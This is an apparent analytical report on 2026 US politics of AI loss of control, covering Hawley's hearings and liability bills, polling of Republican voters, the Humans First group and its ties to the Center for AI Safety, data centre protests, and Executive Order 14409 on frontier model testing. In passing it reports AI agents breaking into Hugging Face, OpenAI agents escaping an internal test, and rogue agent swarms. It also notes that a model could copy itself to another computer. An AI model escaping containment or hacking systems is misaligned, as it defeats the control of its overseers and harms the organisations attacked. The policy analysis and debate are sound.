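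Hawley invited Altman to a hearing on 30 September, but Altman did not attend. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived the previous Friday. Three of the five witnesses who testified work at organisations that specialise in the dangers of advanced AI: Chris Painter of METR, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Opponents could easily have called any of them a doomer. Hawley had them testify anyway, though by then the break-in had made their subject hard to ignore.

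The other Republicans were less receptive. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Rick Scott of Florida repeatedly warned that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life, and said America had to stay competitive. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears but insisted that innovation continue. Ashley Moody, also of Florida, brought up fraud and harm to children, and asked about requiring companies to report incidents.

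Hawley used the hearing to promote another bill, which he introduced with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, writes that it would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, developers for reckless design and operators for reckless deployment. Hawley argues that an agent is a product, so if it crashes a hospital's emergency room, the people who made it should be responsible.

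Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the subcommittee that existing criminal law might not be enough to deal with hacking by AI agents. Hacking offences can require proof of intent, and the law is written for human culprits. If agents break into a company without being told to, a prosecutor may find no one who intended it. Ohm wanted Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, which would make them pay for harm without proof that they were careless.

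Liability bears on loss of control because a company that expects to pay for its agents' crimes has more reason to keep them contained. It works best for accidents on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in. If the damage exceeds everything the company owns, the threat of a lawsuit is a much weaker deterrent, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Hobbhahn's proposal is better suited to the worst cases because it would require evaluations while companies develop AI and use it internally, before anything has gone wrong outside.

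### Anna Paulina Luna and the special session

Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called in September for a special session of Congress on AI. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that the House then had four legislative days left before members went home to campaign. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, rejected a special session, arguing that hurried rules would make America lose the race with China.

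Luna openly disagreed with her party's leader weeks before an election, which suggests she thought the issue mattered to her voters or to the country. But a special session would not have committed Congress to a particular policy. Members could have used it to require a kill switch for powerful models, or to argue about data centres and chatbots. She also spoke up days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about extinction and his former boss, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of development, so it would be hard to credit any outside messenger with persuading her.

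### What Republican voters told pollsters

Luna and Hawley may be closer to Republican voters on AI than their party's leaders are. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 American adults, half of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, as Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports. It also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 77% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats wanted regulatory guardrails on AI.

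The Future of Life Institute (FLI) polled Republican voters in May 2026, as Trump was deciding whether to sign an order on testing AI models. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that 79% wanted the government to test models for safety before release, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security.

Pew has no stake in the answer, but FLI and the AI Policy Institute both campaign for stricter rules. Neither article gives the sample or exact wording for their polls, so the percentages are best read as a sign of general support. The 87% figure is unsurprising if the question told people that the model was a threat to the country, since few voters of either party would want the government to do nothing.

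None of these results measures concern about loss of control specifically. Someone who dislikes AI summaries in search results could tell Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI. Kahn attributes Republicans' unease mainly to jobs, education and children's mental health, along with data centres and a feeling among many religious Christians that AI is a false god.

The November midterm elections left the same uncertainty. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined the two subjects, and the poll included Democrats as well as Republicans. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres, which suggests that many were thinking about the data centres themselves.

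### How dependable are these allies?

Hawley is a better ally than his 2025 speech would suggest. He supported federal oversight two years before the speech and proposed mandatory testing the month he gave it, well before the break-in made either popular in Washington. His distrust of AI companies doesn't depend on donors or on any philosophy about future generations, so opponents can't easily undermine it by tracing money. He has also moved towards the scientists' position, and his language on loss of control, if anything, became stronger between 2025 and 2026.

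Very few of Hawley's Republican colleagues have joined him, however. In September 2026 he and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on the testing bill, writing that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that Johnson signalled no action before the election and that Trump dismissed the danger as a hoax. By 4 December none of Hawley's AI bills had become law.

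The populists' other commitments could also hinder efforts to make AI safer. AI companies want one set of national rules in place of many state ones, and Congress may have to offer them that in return for mandatory testing. Republicans who fought for states' rights in 2025 would find this bargain hard to accept. A campaign to reserve truck driving for humans would take up time and goodwill without making any frontier model safer.

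Some of the Republicans who have done most on loss of control are not known as populists. Nathaniel Moran of Texas agreed with Mark Beall in 2025 that AI must not be allowed to build its own successors. He is now co-sponsoring a House bill with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, to require a human-operated kill switch. The bill addresses loss of control more directly than measures on children or jobs do. In November Moran became a co-chair of a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

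The election changed how useful such allies are. Democrats won 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 in the House, so Hawley will lose his subcommittee chairmanship in January, while Blumenthal will be in the majority. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so if every Democrat supported the testing bill, Hawley and three other Republicans would be enough to pass it there. Overriding a Trump veto would take two thirds of each chamber, or at least 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans.

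Lau and colleagues cite a report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a broad bill on advanced AI, and might advance it without Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who wrote it with her. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, which should appeal more to Hawley than to AI companies.

Cruz may matter more than any of the populists, since he could bring conventional Republicans with him. He led the Senate campaign to ban state AI laws, and the testing bill was still in his committee a year after its introduction. After the election he opposed moving AI to a new select committee but told reporters he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

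## Humans First and its origins in the Center for AI Safety

Humans First rallies conservatives against AI companies. Hawley came to distrust those companies without help from AI safety groups, but staff of one such group, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), incorporated Humans First in January 2026. CAIS also lent it money to get started. The chair of Humans First, Amy Kremer, is a Trump supporter who helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

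The fullest account of the group's origins comes from Transformer, whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, has also given CAIS millions of dollars. Transformer discloses its funding, and several of its findings are awkward for CAIS, which makes those findings easier to trust.

### Joe Allen's talks with CAIS

Joe Allen was a concert rigger before he became a technology writer and then an editor on *War Room*, Steve Bannon's show. His main worry about AI is transhumanism, the belief that Hawley attacked in his 2025 speech. Allen thinks it should trouble Christians in particular, because it holds that human inventions can supersede God's creation. By May 2025 he was already summing up his views as "Humans First".

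The people Allen calls "doomers", who expect AI to bring collective ruin, have never convinced him, and he considers their warnings exaggerated. But he found the warnings compelling enough to build a social movement on, and he shared some of their concerns. By his account, he began discussing such a movement in the summer of 2025 with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run CAIS. They agreed that conservatives would change their minds if someone explained the issue to them.

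They agreed about the audience, but much less about the danger. CAIS had organised the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Someone who joins a campaign believing that AI offends God may well support strict rules, but has no special reason to care whether a model would resist being switched off.

In January 2026, Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, a CAIS colleague who worked on special projects, incorporated a California organization that became Humans First. They planned for it to have a right wing and a left wing, and needed someone to lead each.

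### Why CAIS wanted Kremer

Members of CAIS asked several people in AI safety who could lead the conservative half. One of them was Brendan Steinhauser, who had started an AI safety super PAC with Mark Beall in 2024 and now leads the Alliance for Secure AI. Steinhauser had been an organiser in the Tea Party, the conservative movement that began in 2009 against taxes and government spending. He recommended Kremer, whom he considered unusually good at getting people to act and at handling the press. Tom Gaitens, now an adviser to Humans First, also helped recruit her. She had already met Allen in December.

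Kremer organised some of the Tea Party's first protests and later ran its national bus tours. She then founded a series of groups to support Trump. She was one of the first to promote the false claim that Barack Obama was born abroad, and she was a leading denier of Trump's defeat in 2020. She helped get the permit for the 6 January rally, though she took no part in the attack on the Capitol.

Kremer's record made her useful to a group trying to reach Trump's supporters, because nobody could easily accuse her of disloyalty to him, though many people would see the same record as a reason to avoid her. She told Transformer, "I know the president can be moved on issues."

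In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), she said she joined because she had heard more and more stories about chatbots that manipulated children or helped adults commit crimes or kill themselves. She was also horrified to learn how much AI companies were spending on lobbying. She described her agenda as putting families first and said it fitted Trump's positions. The same concerns got Hawley's chatbot bill through committee, and none of them depends on AI escaping human control.

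### The launch and Sacks's post

Humans First launched publicly in March 2026 with a tour of town halls. Kremer ran its right wing, and Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who had organised events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, ran its left. The group's main campaign asked politicians to refuse money from "Big AI", a list of 11 companies and their largest investors, according to the independent newsletter Spitfire News. The list included Anthropic, in which Dustin Moskovitz had invested, and this is hard to reconcile with the suspicion that the group was a front for his interests.

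The tour began in Florida, where Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, had proposed an "AI Bill of Rights" that would stop children from opening accounts with companion chatbots without a parent's consent. The state senate passed it, but the house speaker refused to hold a vote. Kremer led a group to the speaker's office to demand one.

Later that month more than 50 people came to a church hall in Manhattan, including engineers at AI companies and neighbours worried about electricity prices. All three organisers who spoke had a background on the left, and Spitfire News reports that they said AI might surpass human intelligence and kill everyone. McCoy told the audience that people who disagreed about politics should fight it out on other issues, "not under the tyranny of Skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. The message therefore included loss of control from the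 start, at least before a liberal audience in New York.

Half an hour into the meeting, David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, shared an essay on X that attacked the group, and called it "a censorship power play". NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that his post got more than 21 million views, and that Elon Musk, the world's richest man and the owner of a rival AI company, shared it and called the essay "troubling". At the time, the group had been holding meetings in church halls for a few weeks.

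### The astroturf charge

Jordan Schachtel, who wrote the essay, publishes The Dossier and advises a group called Innovation Council Action on policy. Transformer counts him among the "accelerationists", who want as few limits on AI as possible. He sets out his case at length in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, which repeats parts of the March essay word for word. It runs roughly as follows:

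1. Effective altruists want the government to regulate AI, but conservatives distrust them because their donors are progressives from the San Francisco Bay Area.
2. They therefore needed a vehicle that did not look like theirs, so two CAIS employees set up Humans First without advertising where they worked.
3. They recruited Allen to make the group look conservative, with help from the Future of Life Institute (FLI).
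4. Their real aim is to control what AI systems are allowed to say, under the name of safety.

Others added to the charge. In June, Parker Thayer, an investigator at the Capital Research Center, a right-wing group that looks into nonprofits, noticed that the Humans First privacy policy mentioned Action Network. This online organising and fundraising service advertises itself as a way to build "progressive" power. The investor Marc Andreessen called the finding "concerning". The centre's suspicions went beyond effective altruism. The blurb for *Who Funds That? Episode 11*, a podcast episode by Thayer and Watson (2026), raised the possibility that "foreign interests, radical socialists, and cynical AI companies" were misleading the public about AI.

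The factual parts of the charge are mostly right:

| Claim | Best evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| CAIS staff founded the group | Transformer names Zhang and Agarwal as the people who incorporated it | True, though Allen helped plan it |
| CAIS paid for the start | An organiser told NBC News about a loan; Kremer said in the summer that the group had not repaid it | True, but the amount is secret |
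| Coefficient Giving gave CAIS over $12 million | Transformer counts more than $10.5 million from November 2022 to early 2024 | Plausible, if later grants are included |
| The group uses a progressive fundraising platform | Its own privacy policy, as Thayer found | True, but the platform does not show who donates |

The critics did not consider a simple explanation for the platform. Until April the group had a left wing, run by people who had worked on progressive campaigns and probably used the software they knew. Berrien also got the order of events wrong in *Fake MAGA?*, an article for the conservative Daily Wire. He presented the group's nonpartisan label as a retreat from its "America First" position, but the group had described itself as nonpartisan first.

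Schachtel's account of people's motives is much weaker than his account of the paperwork. Allen had been attacking transhumanism on Bannon's show for years, and he told NBC News, "I have not been head-hunted and stooged." As evidence that FLI helped recruit him, Schachtel cites Max Tegmark's invitations to a private gathering in Manhattan and to the New Orleans conference behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The conference understandably looked sinister, since The Verge reports that it was so secret that guests didn't know who else was coming. But the declaration was FLI's project and Humans First was CAIS's, so an invitation to discuss the declaration doesn't show that FLI helped create Humans First.

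The censorship claim has the least evidence behind it. Schachtel mentions the group's support for state AI Bills of Rights, but the one it campaigned for in Florida came from a conservative governor. People on the left had a different objection to that bill. Spitfire News pointed out that checking children's ages may mean collecting everyone's identity documents, and that the New York audience had just said it was worried about mass surveillance.

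Whether "astroturf" is the right word depends on how much the group concealed. Organisers admitted the link to CAIS when reporters asked in March, within weeks of the launch, but they had not volunteered it. When Transformer asked about other funders in the summer, Humans First did not answer. This lack of disclosure gave critics something to uncover, whereas Americans for Responsible Innovation is open about its money from Coefficient Giving. Humans First still hasn't published the terms of its loan.

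### The replies

CAIS replied to Sacks on X that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better," even though it had taken more than $10 million from the movement's largest funder. CAIS was denying that it held effective altruist beliefs, but it did not address Schachtel's strongest evidence, which was about who had founded the group and who had paid for it.

A political conservative who was both an effective altruist and a member of Humans First objected more openly. He wrote online that Sacks had misrepresented the campaign and that effective altruists should fight back harder when senior officials smeared them. He had given an interview about AI risk for *War Room*, so he is a counterexample to the idea that effective altruists can only pretend to be conservatives. But he was a poor choice to rebut the charge in public, because his membership was another link between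 Humans First and effective altruism. Another effective altruist advised him that the best rebuttals would come from fair-minded people outside the movement.

Kremer was such a person, or at least an outsider. She said that she had learned what effective altruism was only a couple of months earlier, and that some of her staff probably still didn't know. She told the Washington Examiner, "I don't know who he is," referring to Moskovitz. She said that her group had taken no money from him, that he had not given to CAIS for several years, and that Humans First was already separate from CAIS when she joined.

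The first claim is true in the narrow sense that nobody has found a payment from Moskovitz to Humans First. The loan came from an organisation he had helped to finance, although no source shows that his grants funded the loan. Transformer's count of grants stops in early 2024, about two years before Kremer spoke, so it doesn't show whether the second claim is true. The third is at most formally true, since CAIS had asked for the names of possible leaders and Kremer was one of the people suggested.

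Kremer's most persuasive reply was "I am not for sale." She told Transformer that if she were, she would have sold out long ago and avoided the past five years, which she described as hell. Nobody has produced evidence that money changed her opinions, but Schachtel's argument doesn't depend on any, because an organiser with their own purpose can choose a speaker who already holds useful views. The same is true of Hinton and the extinction statement, although Hinton only signed CAIS's sentence, while Kremer went to work for a group that CAIS had set up.

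### From two wings to one

In April, a month after the New York meeting, Humans First announced that it was now an organisation of "grassroots conservatives committed to fighting for an America First AI policy", with Kremer as chair. She said the bipartisan version had been a great idea in theory, but that left and right use different words and work in different ways. Her supporters also had to trust the people she worked with, and McCoy had worked to elect a different presidential candidate from the one they wanted.

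That reason is plausible, but Transformer concluded that the criticism on X and in private conversations also played a significant part, because Trump listened to several of the critics and distrusts groups that are friendly with Democrats. If so, the label led the group to reorganise within about six weeks of its launch, even though most voters had never heard of the dispute.

The group lost two of its founding figures because of the rebrand. Allen left because he had wanted a movement that belonged to neither party, though he joked that this might be a pipe dream. McCoy helped turn the left wing into a separate organisation, then departed before it was ready. Kremer hired six advisers and staff, many of them from Trump's campaigns. One of the six had signed a certificate falsely declaring that Trump had won Georgia in 2020.

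Becoming more conservative did not satisfy the conservative critics. Thayer's complaint came two months after the rebrand, when he could present the progressive software as a sign of hypocrisy. The Bull Moose Project, an America First group, claimed that the effective altruist movement was hiring Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover". Schachtel saw Kremer's conservatism as a pretense. Nathan Leamer, who helps lead the advocacy arm of a super PAC backed by Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, objected instead to her record on the right and compared her to the general who led the storming of the Bastille.

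Kremer's new position let her do things CAIS could not have done under its own name. In May she organised a letter from more than 60 Trump supporters asking him to have frontier models examined before release. By July, despite attacks from the president's allies, she was meeting lawmakers to argue for AI safety and against data centres. Opposition to data centres was already popular by then, though, and some of those lawmakers may have wanted to discuss only that.

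### The protests of July 2026

In June Kremer announced a day of protest against AI data centres. Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* described rallies planned in five states. On 18 July people held 142 protests in 42 states, according to Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026). CAIS's money accounts for hardly any of this growth. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in June, only 14% of Americans said they would support an AI data centre in their community.

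The local organisers had mostly local reasons. Christie Compton of Breckinridge County, Kentucky, worried about the water supply because city water does not reach everyone in the county, she told WKU Public Radio in *As data centers spring up in Kentucky, local organizers rally citizens* (2026). Her county had passed a one-year moratorium the previous November, before Humans First existed.

The protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, shows how Kremer's involvement could lose Humans First support on the left. Renee Spaziani, who helped organise the protest, received emails from progressives who thought that Humans First might also stand for white nationalism, immigration raids and attacks on women's rights. Spaziani did not know that Kremer had helped to organise the 6 January rally until a journalist told her on the day of the protest. She said she was there to oppose the data centre, and belonged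 to neither left nor right.

More than 30 people came in heavy rain and wildfire smoke. The attendees Transformer interviewed included Democrats, Republicans and people fed up with both parties. They knew little about Humans First beyond its name. A *New York Post* writer in the crowd thought it looked like "mostly lefties", according to The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But*. Some progressives may have stayed at home because of Kremer, but there is no count of them.

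Schachtel made a new complaint the day before. In The Dossier's *Astroturf Exposed* (2026), he identified local organisers in California, New York and Nevada who were Democrats or had attacked Trump's supporters, and argued that the "conservative" protests were a fraud. Schachtel had a point about the branding, since Kremer had presented Humans First as a conservative group since April. But Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026) had reported a month earlier that anyone was welcome to take part. The new complaint also weakens his old one. Left-wing residents who organise a protest under a right-wing group's banner because they don't want a data centre next door are very unlike a manufactured movement. Schachtel also wrote that public concern was genuine and widespread.

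### What the protesters asked for

Humans First opposed a national moratorium on data centre construction and wanted each community to decide. Reuters' *US data center protests go national as backlash grows* reports that organisers asked developers to be open about their plans, protect water and health, and create well-paid union jobs. New York became the first state to impose a moratorium the same week, and Kremer did not support that either.

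A national limit on data centres could slow the race to superintelligence, because training the largest models takes enormous numbers of chips. Local vetoes would slow it only if nearly every community used them. Otherwise, a company that loses a vote in Kentucky can build in a county that wants the tax revenue and train the same model there.

A version of Humans First's data centre website, *Big Tech is building in your backyard. You weren't asked*, lists "existential risk" last among seven dangers, after others such as mass surveillance, lost jobs and harm to children. The group calls itself "pro-innovation" on the same page. Jason Hausenloy, CAIS's head of policy, speaking for himself, still thought Humans First was aligned with CAIS's mission because both wanted ordinary Americans to have a say in decisions that an elite was making for them. That is a much looser goal than preventing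 extinction, and people in AI safety disagree about whether an alliance based on it is worthwhile.

In the autumn Kremer took her campaign on a five-week bus tour of more than 8,000 miles. It ended at the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, according to Al Bayan's *قواعد ترامب تصطدم بعمالقة التقنية وتناهض «الذكاء الفائق»*. The group's 13-point charter for the tour concentrated on citizens' rights, local control and unconstitutional surveillance. At a panel with AI specialists in Berkeley, Kremer rejected the idea that a machine could have a soul or consciousness of its own. Many of her supporters would agree, but the loss-of-control argument doesn't require machines to have either. A system with neither could still copy itself to another computer if that helped it finish a task.

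## The May 2026 letter to Trump and the order on model testing

On 15 May 2026 Humans First sent President Trump a letter in which more than 60 of his supporters asked for an executive order to stop companies from releasing dangerous frontier models until the government had tested and approved them. On 2 June Trump signed an order on testing frontier models. This is weak evidence of the letter's influence, because compliance was voluntary and officials had started work on the order before the letter arrived.

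### What the signatories wanted

The signatories wrote that AI had gone far beyond chatbots that help with homework. Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release* quotes them as saying it could endanger cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, financial systems, elections, biosecurity and the military. According to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*, they added that some companies had openly discussed selling their most capable systems to countries with different values. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* reports that they also worried about children, workers and the American "way of life".

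The letter's signers wanted "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" before deployment. They noted that the government already controls nuclear materials and certifies aircraft, and wanted the same care for AI that could help people design bioweapons or break into infrastructure. They also accused "unelected elites" of experimenting on the public. Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) quotes them as saying that nobody could trust the companies "to police themselves".

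This went further than Hawley's testing bill, which gives the government no power to block a release, whereas an aviation regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft.

The dangers that reporters found in the letter all involve people misusing AI or companies releasing it recklessly, and none involves loss of control. The signatories came closest in a sentence quoted in The Daily Beast's *MAGA Revolt as 60 Rebels Gang Up to Confront Trump*, which warns that dangerous systems could be "used by the companies themselves, with unacceptably high levels of risk". That warning would cover the internal test from which OpenAI's agents escaped two months later. But the signatories' remedy might not have applied to the test because, like Hawley's bill, it restricts only deployment.

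Compulsory approval could still help against loss of control if the examiners knew to look for it.

### Who signed

More than half of the signatories, about three dozen, were church leaders. The others included Steve Bannon, Amy Kremer of Humans First, Ryan Girdusky of the conservative 1776 Project PAC, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller and regional activists.

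At least two came from AI safety groups. Jason Van Beek works for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and Brendan Steinhauser leads the Alliance for Secure AI. Neither hid his employer. Axios, which first reported the letter, accurately introduced Steinhauser as a conservative anti-AI activist but did not indicate that he had worked on AI safety since 2024.

The letter had an organisational tie to effective altruism's donors through the Center for AI Safety, whose staff had founded Humans First. The tie was already public, but Axios, Gizmodo and Fortune left it out and described Humans First as a conservative group. Bannon and the pastors have no evident tie of their own.

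### An order already in preparation

Washington's interest in testing had grown quickly since April, when Anthropic said it would limit the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit software flaws. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) says the announcement "set off alarm bells". Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible order that spring, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made review of new models mandatory.

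Companies were also agreeing to tests without an order. On 5 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Knowledge Hub Media, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*). OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024.

On 11 May Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Trump to commend his administration's "reported intent to screen frontier AI models" before release. The Humans First letter came four days later, so Kremer and her co-signatories can't have given the White House the idea.

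Trump's advisers disagreed about how far the order should go. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a system like the one for approving new drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, saying the president was not in the business of picking winners and losers. By the third week of May, the draft order made testing voluntary, allowing companies to submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release.

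*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how, on Wednesday 20 May, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. Trump called it off on Thursday while some of the guests were travelling. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

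### Why Trump backed out

David Sacks had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March but still had influence with the president. He had taken part in a review of the order that week, and White House officials thought he was generally happy with it, according to a senior official cited in *White House yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*. He then raised objections directly with Trump. Kahn cites a Politico report that Sacks feared the voluntary review would work like a licence and that a future administration could easily make it compulsory.

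Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk also spoke to Trump, although accounts differ about when. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) puts their calls between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk said on X that he had talked to Trump only after the decision and didn't know what was in the order. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reports that people at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office sympathised with the industry's objections. But the industry was divided, since both OpenAI and Anthropic favoured the order.

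One person familiar with the decision told Axios that the order was unnecessary and "just something doomers wanted". The person used this label even though three dozen church leaders and the president's former chief strategist had by then asked for something much stricter. The remark shows that the label was still in use around the White House, but it is poor evidence that the label caused the retreat, because it comes from a single anonymous source who also said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation".

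### Executive Order 14409

Twelve days after cancelling the ceremony, Trump signed a weaker version. The text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up the review roughly like this:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
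2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order's 30-day window comes before a model's release to partners, which may be earlier than its public release. Many news reports described it as a window before public release. The order does not specify what should happen if the tests go badly.

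| | The letter | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory or voluntary | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Power to block a release | Yes, by refusing approval | None, and an explicit statement that the order authorises no licensing |
| Who tests | The federal government | Federal agencies, with the NSA's director deciding which models qualify |
| Which dangers | Cyberattacks, bioweapons, and threats to infrastructure, finance, elections and the military | Advanced cyber abilities |

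The focus on cyber abilities is somewhat relevant to loss of control, because a model that can break into other computers is better equipped to escape from its own. But the tests are meant to measure what a model can do, and a very capable model might never try to escape. Different tests are needed to find out whether it would try, such as giving it a chance to get around its restrictions and watching what it does.

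In CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, Sacks called the change from 90 days to 30 "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their products. He also said the White House had agreed to apply the order only to models that were a big step up in cyber abilities, not to every new version.

People on the letter's side were less satisfied. FLI's president, Anthony Aguirre, called the order an important step but said voluntary frameworks were not enough (Future of Life Institute, *FLI President on the White House Executive Order*, 2026). By 30 July Steinhauser was writing to Trump again. Carson and Steinhauser (2026) asked for "meaningful pre-deployment evaluation", which suggests Steinhauser didn't think the June order provided it.

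The day Trump signed the order, OpenAI published a paper calling for mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models. OpenAI, one of the "elites" that Bannon and his allies had attacked, was therefore closer to their position than Trump was. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI also had commercial reasons, since compulsory reviews favour companies that can afford them.

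### Did the letter influence the order?

The order's contents fit other explanations better. Mythos had alarmed officials because of its cyber abilities, and the order's tests cover only cyber abilities. If the signatories had shaped the text, it would probably have addressed at least one of their other concerns, such as bioweapons or elections.

The choice of the NSA also points to a dispute inside the government. Kahn cites a Washington Post report that the Commerce Department wanted to keep its lead in testing models while the intelligence agencies competed for the job. CAISI's experts didn't necessarily have access to classified information or the most advanced cyber skills. The final order gave the key decision to the head of an intelligence agency and gave Commerce a consulting role.

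The dates also count against the claim. Within a week of receiving the letter, Trump cancelled even the voluntary order, and the version he eventually signed was further from what the signatories wanted than the draft he was considering when they wrote.

The letter could still have mattered by keeping Trump from abandoning the subject after 21 May, since it and FLI's poll of Republican voters the next day were evidence that part of his base wanted action. But a simpler explanation for his return to the subject is that officials cut the review to 30 days, which removed Sacks's objection that it would slow down new models, and that the danger from Mythos hadn't gone away.

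In these accounts, White House sources credit Sacks and the technology executives with stopping the order, and none credits the letter with reviving it. But an official who had given way to Bannon might not want to tell reporters, and there is no public record of what Bannon or Kremer said to Trump privately. Daniel Schiff, a policy scientist at Purdue University, told WCBM at the time that it was an open question whether the letter would change anything "by itself". He expected more from a coalition that could fund candidates and talk to church groups over a longer period.

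The signatories may also have asked the wrong person, since binding rules on AI would have to come from Congress, as Prairie Public noted. A presidential order requiring every developer to get a licence would probably have been challenged in court.

### Warner and the complaint about secrecy

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing power, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the last restrictions on 30 June.

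Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained about this in a letter to six senior officials on 3 August. In the text released by Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026), they accepted that the security concern may have been real. The government had at first kept its reason secret and later described it as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. The senators argued that "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable" decisions would push customers towards Chinese models, which the US government could not suddenly switch off.

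They asked nine questions, including what standards the government used, which laws it relied on, how a company could appeal, and whether independent experts could help with the tests. They wanted answers within 30 days and, eventually, a law.

The senators came closer to addressing loss of control than Trump's supporters or the order had. They cited the escape of OpenAI's agents the previous month and supported action on "misalignment in the models themselves". But none of their nine questions was about how the government would detect a misaligned model. The senators concentrated on making the rules predictable, which also concerned the AI companies.

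Warner had been more positive in June, when he praised the decision to put the NSA in charge of classified testing. He also accused Trump of redoing the work of President Biden's 2023 AI order, which Trump had "hastily dismantled". The new order is narrower than Biden's. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift from AI safety, such as making systems act on human values, to security against threats like cyberattacks. It also warns that a voluntary scheme will leave gaps if major developers stay out or if 30 days is too short to find the problems.

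The day after the senators wrote, the administration went through its framework for the reviews with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. It did not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

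Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups asked Trump on 9 September to release the framework. The groups ranged from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, and included Steinhauser's alliance but not Humans First. They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller ones. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the testers look for anything beyond cyber abilities while the framework is secret.

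### What changed by December

Trump had apparently not amended the order by 4 December. In October, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu still urged the government to strengthen it. She objected that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it. She wanted independent research centres to check the assessments.

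Trump signed another order on 29 September, but it mainly concerned vocabulary. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", though the legal meaning stays the same for now. Officials may now find it harder to distinguish a warning about superintelligence in the usual sense from a complaint about chatbots.

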